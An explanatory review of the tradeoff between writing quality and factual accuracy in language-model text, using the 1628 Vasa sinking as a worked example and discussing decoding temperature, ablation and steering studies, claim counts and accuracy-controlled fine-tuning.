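# The tradeoff between writing quality and factual accuracy in text from language models, and how model scale affects it

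## What quality, factual accuracy and a tradeoff between them mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People judge the text by how well it reads and whether it is true. In some studies, prompts and training methods that make a model's text more engaging, detailed or inventive also make it less accurate, which researchers call a tradeoff. They disagree about how general the tradeoff is, what causes it and whether it is weaker in larger models. They disagree partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

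Here is a short factual passage, based on the account that the Vasa Museum in Stockholm gives of the ship it houses:

> The Swedish warship Vasa sank in Stockholm harbour on 10 August 1628, minutes after setting sail for the first time. A gust of wind pushed the ship over to port, and water came in through the open gunports. About 30 people died.

And here is the same event as a story:

> On the afternoon of Sunday 10 August 1628, a crowd packed the quay at Stockholm to see Sweden's new warship Vasa sail for the first time. King Gustav II Adolf was among them, and a band played a march. The crew had set four of the ten sails when a small gust tipped the ship, and it came upright again. Then a stronger gust pushed it over to port, and water poured in through the open gunports. Within minutes Vasa lay 32 metres down, and some 30 people were dead.

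The story keeps everything in the plain version and adds eight details:

| Added detail | Can anyone check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It was a Sunday afternoon | Yes | True |
| A crowd packed the quay | Yes | True |
| The crew had set four of ten sails | Yes | True |
| An earlier, smaller gust tipped the ship and it recovered | Yes | True |
| The ship came to rest 32 metres down | Yes | True |
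| The king stood in the crowd | Yes | False |
| A band struck up a march | Probably not | Unknown |
| "Like a tired animal" | Nothing to check | A simile |

According to the Vasa Museum, the king was with his army in Prussia, and the Council of State had to send him a report. The band is less clearly an error. The museum writes that musicians "perhaps" played, but the story presents this as fact.

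### Claims, accuracy and faithfulness

A *claim* is one checkable statement taken from a longer text. The plain passage makes seven: Vasa was a Swedish warship, it sank in Stockholm harbour, it sank on 10 August 1628, it had first set sail minutes earlier, a gust pushed it to port, water came in through open gunports, and about 30 people died. The story makes the same seven claims and seven more, though someone who split its sentences differently might count twelve or seventeen instead of fourteen. The simile is not a claim, because it leaves no reader with a false belief about ships.

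*Factual accuracy* is how far a text's claims agree with the world. One measure of it is *factual precision*, the share of the claims that are true. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, write it as P = S/T, where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the evidence supports. The plain passage scores 7/7, or 100%. The story scores 12/14, or 86%, because the king and the band both count against it. Excluding the band as uncheckable raises the score to 12/13, or 92%.

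*Factual recall* is the share of the relevant facts that a text includes. Unlike precision, it accounts for what the text leaves out. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) compiles a list of facts from reference documents and counts how many of them the text covers. Suppose the list for Vasa has ten facts: the seven above, the earlier gust, the ship's high centre of gravity, and the fact that nobody was ever punished. The plain passage covers seven and the story covers eight. The story therefore has lower precision but higher recall, and anyone who calls it "less accurate" has to specify which measure they mean. Both versions omit the high centre of gravity, which made the ship so easy to tip and is arguably the most important fact. *Beyond Precision* also computes a version of recall that weights each fact by its importance.

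Amatya and colleagues describe recall at a fixed budget K, which can replace such a list and takes less work. It is S/K, capped at 1. With K set at 10, the plain passage scores 0.7 and the story scores 1, because any true claim counts, even the number of sails. The usual way to combine this recall with precision is the harmonic mean, which gives the plain passage 0.82 and the story 0.92, even with the story's claim about the king.

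*Faithfulness* is how closely a text agrees with the source the model was given, whether or not that source is true. Military History Now's *A Fatal First Voyage* (2017) reports that 50 of the Vasa's crew of 133 died, while the Vasa Museum's *The shipwreck* gives about 30 deaths among roughly 150 people aboard. If the museum is right, a summary of the first article that says "50 died" is faithful but inaccurate. Changing the figure to 30 without comment would make the summary accurate but no longer faithful to the article.

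*Hallucination* refers to fluent content that is false or not supported by the given source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of this double meaning. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it meant anything the document did not support, even if it was true. Many current papers use it for any fluent falsehood. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps two separate names, "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination".

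Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state the "reference world" against which they check a text, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A text then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in that world. The correction to 30 deaths is therefore a hallucination if the magazine article is the sole authority, but not if the museum is the reference. They also allow a third verdict, "unknown", which does not automatically count as a hallucination. They want claims to keep their hedges, so that "perhaps musicians played" and "a band struck up a march" remain different claims.

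### Narrative quality and its neighbours

*Narrative quality* is how well a text is written, judged by its coherence, engagement, style and vividness. The rater can be a person or a *model judge*, which is a language model that scores another model's output. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis of 1,056 stories on six criteria: relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The human raters in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) used the same six, each on a scale from 1 to 5. None of the six criteria measures whether the events in the story took place. That is reasonable for fiction, but a rater could give the Vasa story top marks without noticing the error about the king.

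Good writing also uses devices that make no factual claim, and automatic checkers can wrongly flag them as errors. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) had a model turn research papers into stories for lay readers. One detector flagged a harmless comparison between a system named HERMES and the Greek messenger god. In the same story, it failed to flag that the model had wrongly expanded "FM" as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models".

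Much of the research on the tradeoff measures properties that are related to narrative quality but distinct from it. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad et al., 2026) measures creativity, partly by how far apart in meaning consecutive sentences are. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) also studies creativity, and measures how rarely a story repeats its own word sequences. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026) measures informativeness, which it defines as the number of facts in a text, right or wrong. A text can score well on any of these measures and still be dull to read, so applying a result about one of them to narrative quality requires further argument.

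### How a model writes

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Decoding* is the rule that turns those probabilities into text. The simplest rule always picks the most likely token. Other rules pick at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely tokens. Decoding doesn't look up facts. Unless someone connects the model to a search tool, it can use only the information stored in its parameters during training and the text in the prompt.

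A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions and please its users, usually in several stages. OLMo 2 7B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. Post-training can teach a model people's taste in prose as well as their preference for correct answers.

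*Model scale* is the size of a model, measured either in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the computation used to train it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers fifteen models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Comparisons of scale are most reliable within a family, because parameter count is a poor guide to ability across families. In the tests for *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a model with 4.7 billion parameters outscored another developer's model with 35.5 billion, though the larger model uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time.

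### Three statements that sound alike

People who write about a quality–accuracy tradeoff may be asserting any of these:

1. Across models, quality and accuracy are correlated.
2. Raising the quality of one model's text lowers its accuracy.
3. No method could raise both.

Writing quality and accuracy can rise together across models even when each model trades one for the other, so a correlation across models is not the same as a tradeoff. Rich households, for example, tend to have both a bigger house and a bigger car than poor ones, yet within each household the money spent on the car can't go toward the house. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* explains the same pattern in animals with the "Y-model" of van Noordwijk and de Jong. Animals differ in how much food or energy they acquire and in how they divide it between two traits. The tradeoff shows up across individuals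 only if they differ more in how they divide it than in how much they acquire. Otherwise, the well-fed animals do better on both traits. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes that only experiments can reveal such tradeoffs beyond doubt. Similarly, a large language model may write better and more accurately than a small one and still lose accuracy each time a user asks for more drama.

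The second statement is a tradeoff, and an experiment can test it by holding the model fixed, changing the prompt or the training, and measuring both quantities. The result applies only to the methods tried. The third statement covers every method, including those not yet invented, so failed attempts can make it more plausible but can't establish it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how higher temperature increases diversity but reduces reliability, which is evidence for the second statement. It also concludes that improving creativity "necessitates reducing accuracy", which is much closer to the third.

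### The tradeoff curve

Take one model and a set of methods M, which might include prompts, decoding rules and kinds of post-training. Each method m yields text with some quality Q(m) and some accuracy A(m). The *tradeoff curve* gives the best accuracy within reach at each level of quality q:

A\*(q) = max { A(m) : m in M, Q(m) ≥ q }

Engineers call this curve a Pareto front. As q rises, the curve can fall or stay flat, but it can't rise, because any method that reaches a high quality also counts at every lower one. There is a tradeoff wherever the curve falls. If the model's best-written text is also its most accurate, there is no tradeoff, because the whole curve is flat.

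Most actual text probably sits below the curve, where a model can improve both quality and accuracy. In the Vasa example, the museum records that foreign agents from all over northern Europe were in Stockholm to see the disaster. Replacing the king with these agents raises the story's precision from 12/14 to 13/14 and, if anything, improves the story, because spies on the quay are a good detail. So a prompt that raises both quality and accuracy doesn't refute the existence of a tradeoff, since the model may have started below its curve. A prompt that raises quality and lowers accuracy doesn't prove that the loss was necessary either, because another prompt might have raised quality as much without losing accuracy.

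The curve also depends on the methods used, and a new method can move it. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to write biographies at a requested level of accuracy. At the same accuracy, the fine-tuned model generally gave more facts than the original model did with the same instruction. The gap was small, and the study measured informativeness rather than writing quality, but a better tradeoff was evidently possible for that model than prompting alone achieved.

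### What scale could change

A larger model could have a better tradeoff curve in two different ways. It could lift the whole curve, so that the model is more accurate at every level of quality. Or it could flatten the curve, so that each gain in quality costs less accuracy. With invented numbers, and quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Accuracy at quality 3 | Accuracy at quality 4 | Loss |
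|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Large, curve lifted | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Large, loss reduced | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

Scale could also do both at once. Comparing only the vivid texts of a small and a large model would give 70% against 80%, or 70% against 77%, which isn't enough to show which has happened. A study needs texts of at least two levels of quality from each model. The result also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in false claims. In the lifted case, the large model loses the same ten points as the small one, but its share of false claims doubles, from 10% to 20%, while the small model's rises by half, from 20% to 30%. Someone who measures the relative increase could fairly say that the tradeoff is worse in the larger model.

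Existing work on scale often measures accuracy alone. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list scholarly references from memory and scored how well these matched real publications. In three of the four model families they compared, scores rose by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each tenfold increase in parameters. Scores in the fourth rose faster, partly because its smallest model started near zero. This is good evidence that larger models remember more, but the prompt always called for a bare list, so the results don't show what happens to the same models' accuracy when a user asks for a story.

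Researchers have offered three explanations for the losses of accuracy they have observed. The first is that the tradeoff is built into the models, because, as Glazer and colleagues argue, some of the internal components that support creative writing also promote factual errors. The second is that richer texts contain more claims, which creates more chances for error. The third is that the loss depends on the method and a good method can avoid it. This view draws on findings like those of Banerjee and colleagues, who found that one technique for reducing hallucination raised creativity, another lowered it and a third barely changed it.

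## The case that the tradeoff is built into language models

A language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by drawing each token from a list of probabilities. If a model had written the Vasa story, it would have produced both the four sails (true) and the king on the quay (false) this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* explains that the basic training objective rewards a model for predicting the next token, and that a token carrying a fact counts exactly as much as a filler token. A model therefore does well by learning which continuations are plausible, and these include most true continuations but also many false ones.

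Fiction consists largely of convincing details about things that never happened, and a model can write it only if it gives such details a decent probability. The case for a built-in tradeoff is that the model then also gives them some probability when it writes a history or a news report. Glazer and colleagues suggest that this type of creativity can "leak" into uses where nobody wants it. If they are right, a model that is good at inventing details on request will also invent them when the user wants facts, and better prompts can at best reduce the problem.

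The idea predates most of the evidence for it. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) asked whether hallucinations might contain creativity and pointed to historical cases in which errors led to discoveries. It acknowledged that research on the link was still limited.

### Fresh words and false words

The argument is easiest to see in decoding. Take two gaps in an account of the sinking: "Water ___ in through the gunports" and "That day the king was in ___". Suppose that a model gives the four candidates for each gap the same probabilities, 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% (the numbers are invented). Here is how often each word would come up under different settings, with top-p applied at temperature 1:

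| Verb | Place | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poured | Prussia | 83% | 60% | 43% | 71% | 63% |
| rushed | Stockholm | 14% | 25% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| surged | Uppsala | 2% | 10% | 17% | 0% | 11% |
| shouldered | Denmark | 1% | 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The model first produces a raw score z for every token. Temperature, T, divides these scores before they become probabilities:

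p(x) = exp(z_x / T) / Σ exp(z_v / T)

The sum runs over all tokens v. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At T = 0.5 it squares the probabilities before rescaling, which makes unlikely tokens even less likely.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. If the most likely word has a probability of 60% and the next has 25%, setting p to 0.7 keeps both, because the first alone is below 70%.

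"Shouldered" is the freshest of the four verbs and also the least likely. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases its probability from under 1% to 12%, but also increases the probability of putting the king in the wrong place from 17% to 57%. Setting top-p to 0.7 rules out Uppsala and Denmark, but also "surged" and "shouldered". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, real models produce accurate but repetitive text at temperatures of roughly 0.1 to 0.5, and varied but often false text at 1 to 2.

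The example exaggerates the tradeoff, though, because it gives both gaps the same probabilities. A model that has learned where the king was might put 99% on Prussia and split the last 1% among the other places. A temperature of 2 would still raise the chance of an error from 1% to about 15%. But top-p at 0.97 would keep all four verbs, because the first three add up to only 95%, and only one place, because Prussia alone exceeds 97%. The model would then write "shouldered" one time in twenty and always put the king in Prussia.

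So the sampling argument is strongest when the model hasn't learned the fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* itself distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, where the model lacks knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, where several continuations are equally acceptable. Either kind can produce probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5%. A sampling rule based only on those percentages has to treat both kinds the same way, and a user who sets one temperature for the whole text applies it to both.

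It is also unclear whether random sampling counts as creativity. The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* draws on psychological research that treats creative thought as a search. The search is "blind" because nobody knows the solution in advance, but it isn't random, and someone has to evaluate the results. Sampling at a high temperature generates candidates but doesn't evaluate them. It would occasionally produce "shouldered", and at other times a verb that makes no sense. A writer can try ten verbs and keep the best without also choosing the king's location at random.

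### The formal tradeoff

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also gives the tradeoff as an equation. Let A be a measure of accuracy, C a measure of creativity, α a positive weight and κ the total capacity of the model. Then

A + αC = κ

If capacity is fixed, any change in one quantity forces an opposite change in the other:

dA = −α dC

The second line follows from the first, but the paper doesn't derive the first line. It introduces that line as something that a natural framework "posits". Assuming that accuracy and creativity draw on one fixed budget already assumes the tradeoff, and the calculus only restates it.

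Oddly, because the equation is an equality, it also implies that any loss of accuracy makes a model more creative, so damaging a model at random would improve its stories. An inequality, A + αC ≤ κ, would be more sensible because it allows a model to be bad at both. It would make the tradeoff curve a straight line sloping down, but someone would still have to show both the straightness and the slope.

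The paper also uses α for two different things. In the equation, α is the amount of accuracy a model loses for each unit of creativity it gains. Later, the paper describes α as reflecting the needs of the task, low for medical advice and high for fiction. But how much a reader cares about creativity can't determine how much accuracy the model loses by being more creative.

The paper's proofs are only about why error is inevitable. One lists every possible model and every possible question, and defines a "truth" under which the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on, so every model is wrong about something. Another uses the halting problem. No program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, so a model that answers such questions will make infinitely many mistakes. A third shows that the number of training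 examples a model needs to learn facts that follow no pattern, such as birth dates, grows at least in proportion to the number of facts.

These results apply however well a model writes. A model that was right 95% of the time at every level of writing quality would be consistent with all of them, and its tradeoff curve would be flat. The proof about arbitrary facts does give some support to the sampling argument, because it suggests that there will always be facts a model hasn't learned, and those are the facts that sampling can cause it to get wrong.

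The same paper argues more loosely that improvisation requires hallucination. Its reasoning is that a model that could produce only text from its training data would never hallucinate but would never write anything new, so writing something new means going beyond the data and risking error. It is doubtful that such a model would never hallucinate, since the paper also reports that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false, and the model would repeat them. More importantly, a new sentence doesn't need an invented fact, as the example of the foreign agents on the quay at Stockholm shows.

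### False replies that read like stories

If invention and error share a source, false text might look more like a story than true text does. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, tested this on three collections of dialogue in which each reply has a label that marks it as hallucinated or not. They trained a classifier to tell stories from other text, using posts from Reddit, and took the probability it gave to "story" as a measure of how story-like a reply was. Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three collections:

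| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | A model (ChatGPT) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The middle column makes the result weaker evidence about language models. The gap is about 0.10 where people wrote some or all of the replies and 0.017 where a model wrote all the false ones. People who are chatting drift into anecdotes that their source doesn't support, but that doesn't show how a language model works. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the relation was very weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 (a measure of fit on which 0 means that story-likeness doesn't help predict coherence).

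A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. In a 2025 experiment that Glazer and colleagues cite, researchers made models answer from intermediate layers instead of the last one and sampled many responses at each. They measured hallucination by the share of wrong responses and creativity by the diversity of responses. The tradeoff appeared at every model size they tested, which is some evidence that scale alone doesn't remove it. However, variety among sampled responses is very different from good storytelling, and people don't normally use a model without its last layers.

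### Components that serve both

The most direct evidence comes from Glazer and colleagues, who altered the workings of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured what happened. In each layer of these models, *attention heads* bring in information from other tokens and an *MLP block*, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running set of numbers that represents the token. The researchers treated every attention head as one component and cut every MLP block into quarters, because disabling a whole block did too much general damage. They then proceeded as follows:

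1. They disabled one component at a time while the model wrote stories. To disable a component, they replaced its output with its average over a reference set of text. The component went on adding its typical amount but no longer responded to the text at hand.
2. They scored the stories on two tests. In one, the model writes up to five sentences around three given words and has to avoid the obvious plot: a story with "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" mustn't be about filling up a car. The score is *surprise*, the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences. In the other test, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges its creativity.
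3. They ranked the components by how far the creativity scores fell without them, averaged the two rankings and took the top ten for each model.
4. They disabled these components one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For comparison, they did the same with 200 components picked at random.

Disabling several of the ten raised accuracy on both sets of questions much more than disabling a random component did. The intact Llama answered that the opera singer born Helen Mitchell was Emma Calvé, but with one attention head disabled it correctly answered Nellie Melba. The intact Qwen answered that the 2006 football World Cup was held in Italy, but with any one of three components disabled it correctly answered Germany.

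This is better evidence for a built-in tradeoff than any evidence about temperature. The researchers used deterministic decoding for the questions, so the errors didn't come from random sampling. The prompt asked for a single word or phrase, and the answers stayed about the same length, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from making fewer claims. The changes also did little general harm. Qwen's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, went from 6.50 to 6.51.

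The second experiment used *steering*, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. Glazer and colleagues took 50 sets of three words and asked for two stories about each, one with the instruction to be original and one with a request for a straightforward story. They averaged the model's internal state over each group of stories and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that leads from plain stories to creative ones. They then added αv to the internal state at every token that the model wrote, where a positive α pushes toward creativity and a negative α pushes away from it. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the equation above.)

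| Model | α | Correct on TriviaQA | Surprise of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 |
| Llama | 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 |
| Llama | +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen | −2 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| Qwen | 0 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Qwen | +2 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering toward creativity lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.2 points and Qwen's by 11.2, while steering away from it raised their accuracy by 4.0 and 5.0 points. Steering also affected scores on other tests of creativity. On a task of finding unusual uses for everyday objects, steering toward creativity raised Llama's score from 19.3 to 28.6.

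The pattern is less consistent at the intermediate settings. At α = +1, Qwen's accuracy was down to 37.5%, and its surprise score had also fallen slightly, from 0.079 without steering to 0.078. At +1.5, both scores were again below their unsteered values. Losing accuracy without gaining surprise looks more like damage than a tradeoff. Even at +2, Qwen lost a quarter of its correct answers while its surprise score rose 5%. The results from negative steering are more convincing, because damage wouldn't make a model better at trivia. But at −1.5, Llama's accuracy was the same 50.2% as without steering, although its stories had become much less surprising.

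Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction from the difference between the model's internal states when it answered trivia questions wrongly and when it answered them correctly. They compared it with the creativity direction by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

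To show that this isn't true of just any two directions, they compared both with a third, for positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, which ought to be unrelated. In Llama it was nearly unrelated, with similarities of −0.07 to creativity and −0.13 to hallucination. In Qwen the figures were −0.46 and −0.39. The paper describes the control as "near zero or negative", but −0.46 is a substantial overlap, and it shows that sizeable similarities can arise in Qwen without an obvious shared mechanism. Sentiment itself doesn't explain Qwen's 0.74, because removing the part of each direction that lies along the sentiment direction lowers it only to about 0.69. Some other common factor could explain it, such as how unusual the words are, since a request for an original story calls for unusual words and trivia questions about obscure people probably produce more wrong answers.

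### From trivia to prose

How far this result applies to writing quality depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested. Both models are small, of nearly the same size, and date from 2024. A story with a high surprise score isn't necessarily good. Most importantly, Glazer and colleagues measured creativity on stories and accuracy on one-phrase answers. They never asked a model for a vivid account of a real event and checked whether its claims were true. In the steering experiment, they forced a model into its story-writing state while it answered quiz questions. They didn't test whether a request for a lively history of the Vasa puts a model into the same state when it has to say where the king was.

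The choice of components also matters. The paper reports accuracy gains only for those of the ten components that clearly beat the random ones, and its lists of corrected answers cover four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If those lists are complete, about half of the components that matter most to creativity did not clearly reduce accuracy. This is a problem for the strongest version of the view, that creativity and inaccuracy can't be separated, and suggests that they overlap only partly.

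Banerjee and colleagues found that one method of reducing hallucination raised creativity, which supports the same conclusion. The steering experiment shows only that one method made the output of two models more surprising and less accurate.

### What accuracy might cost fiction

If the tradeoff is built in, training a model to be reliable should also make its fiction worse. Sui (2026) argues this in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. He gave 28 models the openings of professionally written short stories, some from *The New Yorker*, and had each model continue them. He compared each continuation with the author's own next sentence, at the same length, by measuring how improbable each word was under the model. The professionals' sentences scored 2 to 4 times as high on this measure as the model's own.

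Part of that gap comes from the method. A model samples its continuation from its own probabilities, so the result will tend to have a high probability under that model. Sui recognises the problem and relies mainly on a second measure, how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence, which cancels out much of the model's advantage. On that measure, too, the models' text followed more closely from the preceding story. The plain surprise ratio was about the same for fiction (3.1) as for essays (3.1) and news (3.3), but the gap on the second measure was about a quarter wider for fiction.

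Post-training usually made the models more predictable. On the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio for Gemma-3-4B rose from 2.2 to 3.9 after instruction training. Model size made little difference before post-training, when the ratio differed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest models in a family. Size made more difference after post-training, which widened the gap by 38% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model but by only 8% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

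Sui suggests that developers steer models away from uncertain output to make them factual, and that this flattens their fiction. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because he didn't measure factual accuracy and post-training changes many things at once. In two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the gap didn't widen significantly after post-training, so teaching a model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily widen it.

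Some of the sameness in models' stories comes from preference data, the collections of preferred and rejected answers that developers use in post-training. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. They are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they do occur in preference data. Using these words does not make a model more truthful, so a developer could presumably replace that data and get more varied stories without losing accuracy.

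The link between surprise and good writing is also weak. Sui scored the continuations with a model trained on experts' preferences, and the correlation between surprise and quality averaged 0.07 for the human text and 0.11 for the models' text. For the human text from *The New Yorker*, it was 0.02. A model could therefore become considerably more predictable without its prose getting noticeably worse, at least as that scoring model rates it.

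### Separate modes

Sui, like Glazer and colleagues, suggests that better design might solve the problem. Sui proposes reward models, which score a model's answers during training, that would penalise ambiguity in a medical diagnosis but allow it in a poem. Glazer and colleagues suggest separating creative and factual modes by sending different requests through different parts of the model, training against the overlap between the modes, or framing the task in the prompt. If any of these works, the tradeoff comes from how developers currently build language models and isn't inherent to them.

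The steering experiment gives some reason to think that models have something like separate modes. The creativity direction exists only because asking the same model for an original story and for a plain one produces measurably different states. A model doesn't write everything in its most inventive state, and accuracy fell most when the researchers forced it to stay there. But the separation is incomplete. The prompt for the trivia questions asked for nothing creative, yet steering both models further from creativity still raised their scores by four or five points.

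## The case that texts lose accuracy because they make more claims

A richer text can also be less accurate because of the facts it includes, even if style and accuracy don't conflict. A short account of the Vasa needs the ship, the date and the gust of wind, which any web page about the sinking will mention. A livelier account also needs the number of sails, the depth of the water and the people on the quay, which far fewer pages cover. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that models are less accurate about people and things that appear rarely in their training data. If a richer text includes more of these rarely covered facts, its precision will fall, and a dull text that made the same claims would be just as inaccurate.

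### Six claims

Suppose a model could make six claims about an event, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 of being true, and it starts with the most likely claim and works down. The expected number of true claims is the sum of the probabilities of the claims it makes, and the expected precision is that sum divided by the number of claims. The last column assumes the errors are independent.

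| Claims made | Expected true | Expected false | Expected precision | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 93% |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 84% |
| 4 | 3.63 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.23 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 6 | 4.73 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 20% |

With three claims, the text has an expected precision of 0.94 and 2.8 true claims. With all six, it has an expected precision of 0.79 and 4.7 true claims. The longer text gives the reader almost two more true claims and about one more false one, but precision reflects only the loss. Adding a claim lowers expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to be true than the average of those before it. Even the fourth claim, which is true four times in five, lowers it, and a writer who cared only about precision would stop after the first.

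How many claims the model should make depends on how much harm a false one does. If a false claim does c times as much harm as a true claim does good, then a claim with probability p of being true is worth making when p > c(1 − p), or p > c/(1 + c). When c is 1, the first five claims are worth making and the sixth breaks even. When c is 5, as it might be in a medical leaflet, the threshold is 0.83 and only the first three are worth making.

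In one experiment, nearly empty texts scored best on precision. Amatya and colleagues trained the same model with five published methods for improving accuracy and had every version write biographies. The version trained with a method called FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4%, against 35.1% for the original model. But its biographies averaged only 0.6 checkable claims, 0.4 of them supported, while the original model's averaged 27.6, 12 of them supported.

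A model can also keep its precision high by adding easy claims. About two fifths of the long answers in the same experiment contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the methods that produced long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a more varied set of instructions. So adding claims lowers precision only if they are harder to get right than the others.

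### Asking for a level of accuracy

If poorly known claims are the problem, a model that leaves them out should be more accurate, and the user could decide how many it leaves out. Gong and colleagues tried to build such a control. The user asks for a biography and adds a target, as in "Output information that you deem 90% confident". The target is the share of the biography's claims that should be true. They made training examples from the writing of the model itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2:

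1. The model writes a biography without any instruction about accuracy.
2. GPT-4 splits the biography into single facts.
3. The researchers ask the Mistral model whether each fact is true or false, and take the probability it gives to "True" as its confidence.
4. They delete the fact with the lowest confidence, then the next lowest, until the share of the remaining facts that Wikipedia supports reaches the target.
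5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph and keeps the original wording where possible.

They did this for ten targets from 10% to 100% and skipped any target that a biography couldn't reach. That gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people. The fine-tuned model then had to write biographies of 183 other people in one pass, with nobody deleting anything. The table gives the share of biographies that met each target:

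| Condition | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

When told to be 90% accurate, the original model missed the target 96% of the time, slightly more often than without that instruction. The difference was about three biographies, so the instruction probably had no effect. Fine-tuning helped, but the model still missed the target about seven times in eight.

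Oddly, the fine-tuned model met its accuracy target most often when the target was 100%. A biography without errors also meets the two lower targets, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%. The most likely reason is that the model wrote much less for that target. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, three claims are all true 73% of the time, but thirty claims only 4%.

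But the fine-tuned model didn't improve only by writing less. At equal accuracy, its biographies contain slightly more facts than the original model's, and so slightly more true ones. This also holds at an accuracy of roughly 0.9, though that comparison presumably rests on few of the original model's biographies, since hardly any were 90% accurate.

The training examples are weak evidence that the model can tell its true claims from its false ones, because the researchers checked those examples against Wikipedia. The test is better evidence, because nobody checked or trimmed the biographies before they were scored, and the fine-tuned model's average accuracy still rose with the target. So a model can learn, to some extent, to drop the claims that are more likely to be false, and it can become more accurate without writing plainer prose. This evidence comes from one small model from 2023 and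 covers only biographies.

### Longer answers

The view also predicts that a model's answers become less accurate as they get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and changed only the requested length. They checked every claim against Wikipedia and, if it had no support there, against a Google search. Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

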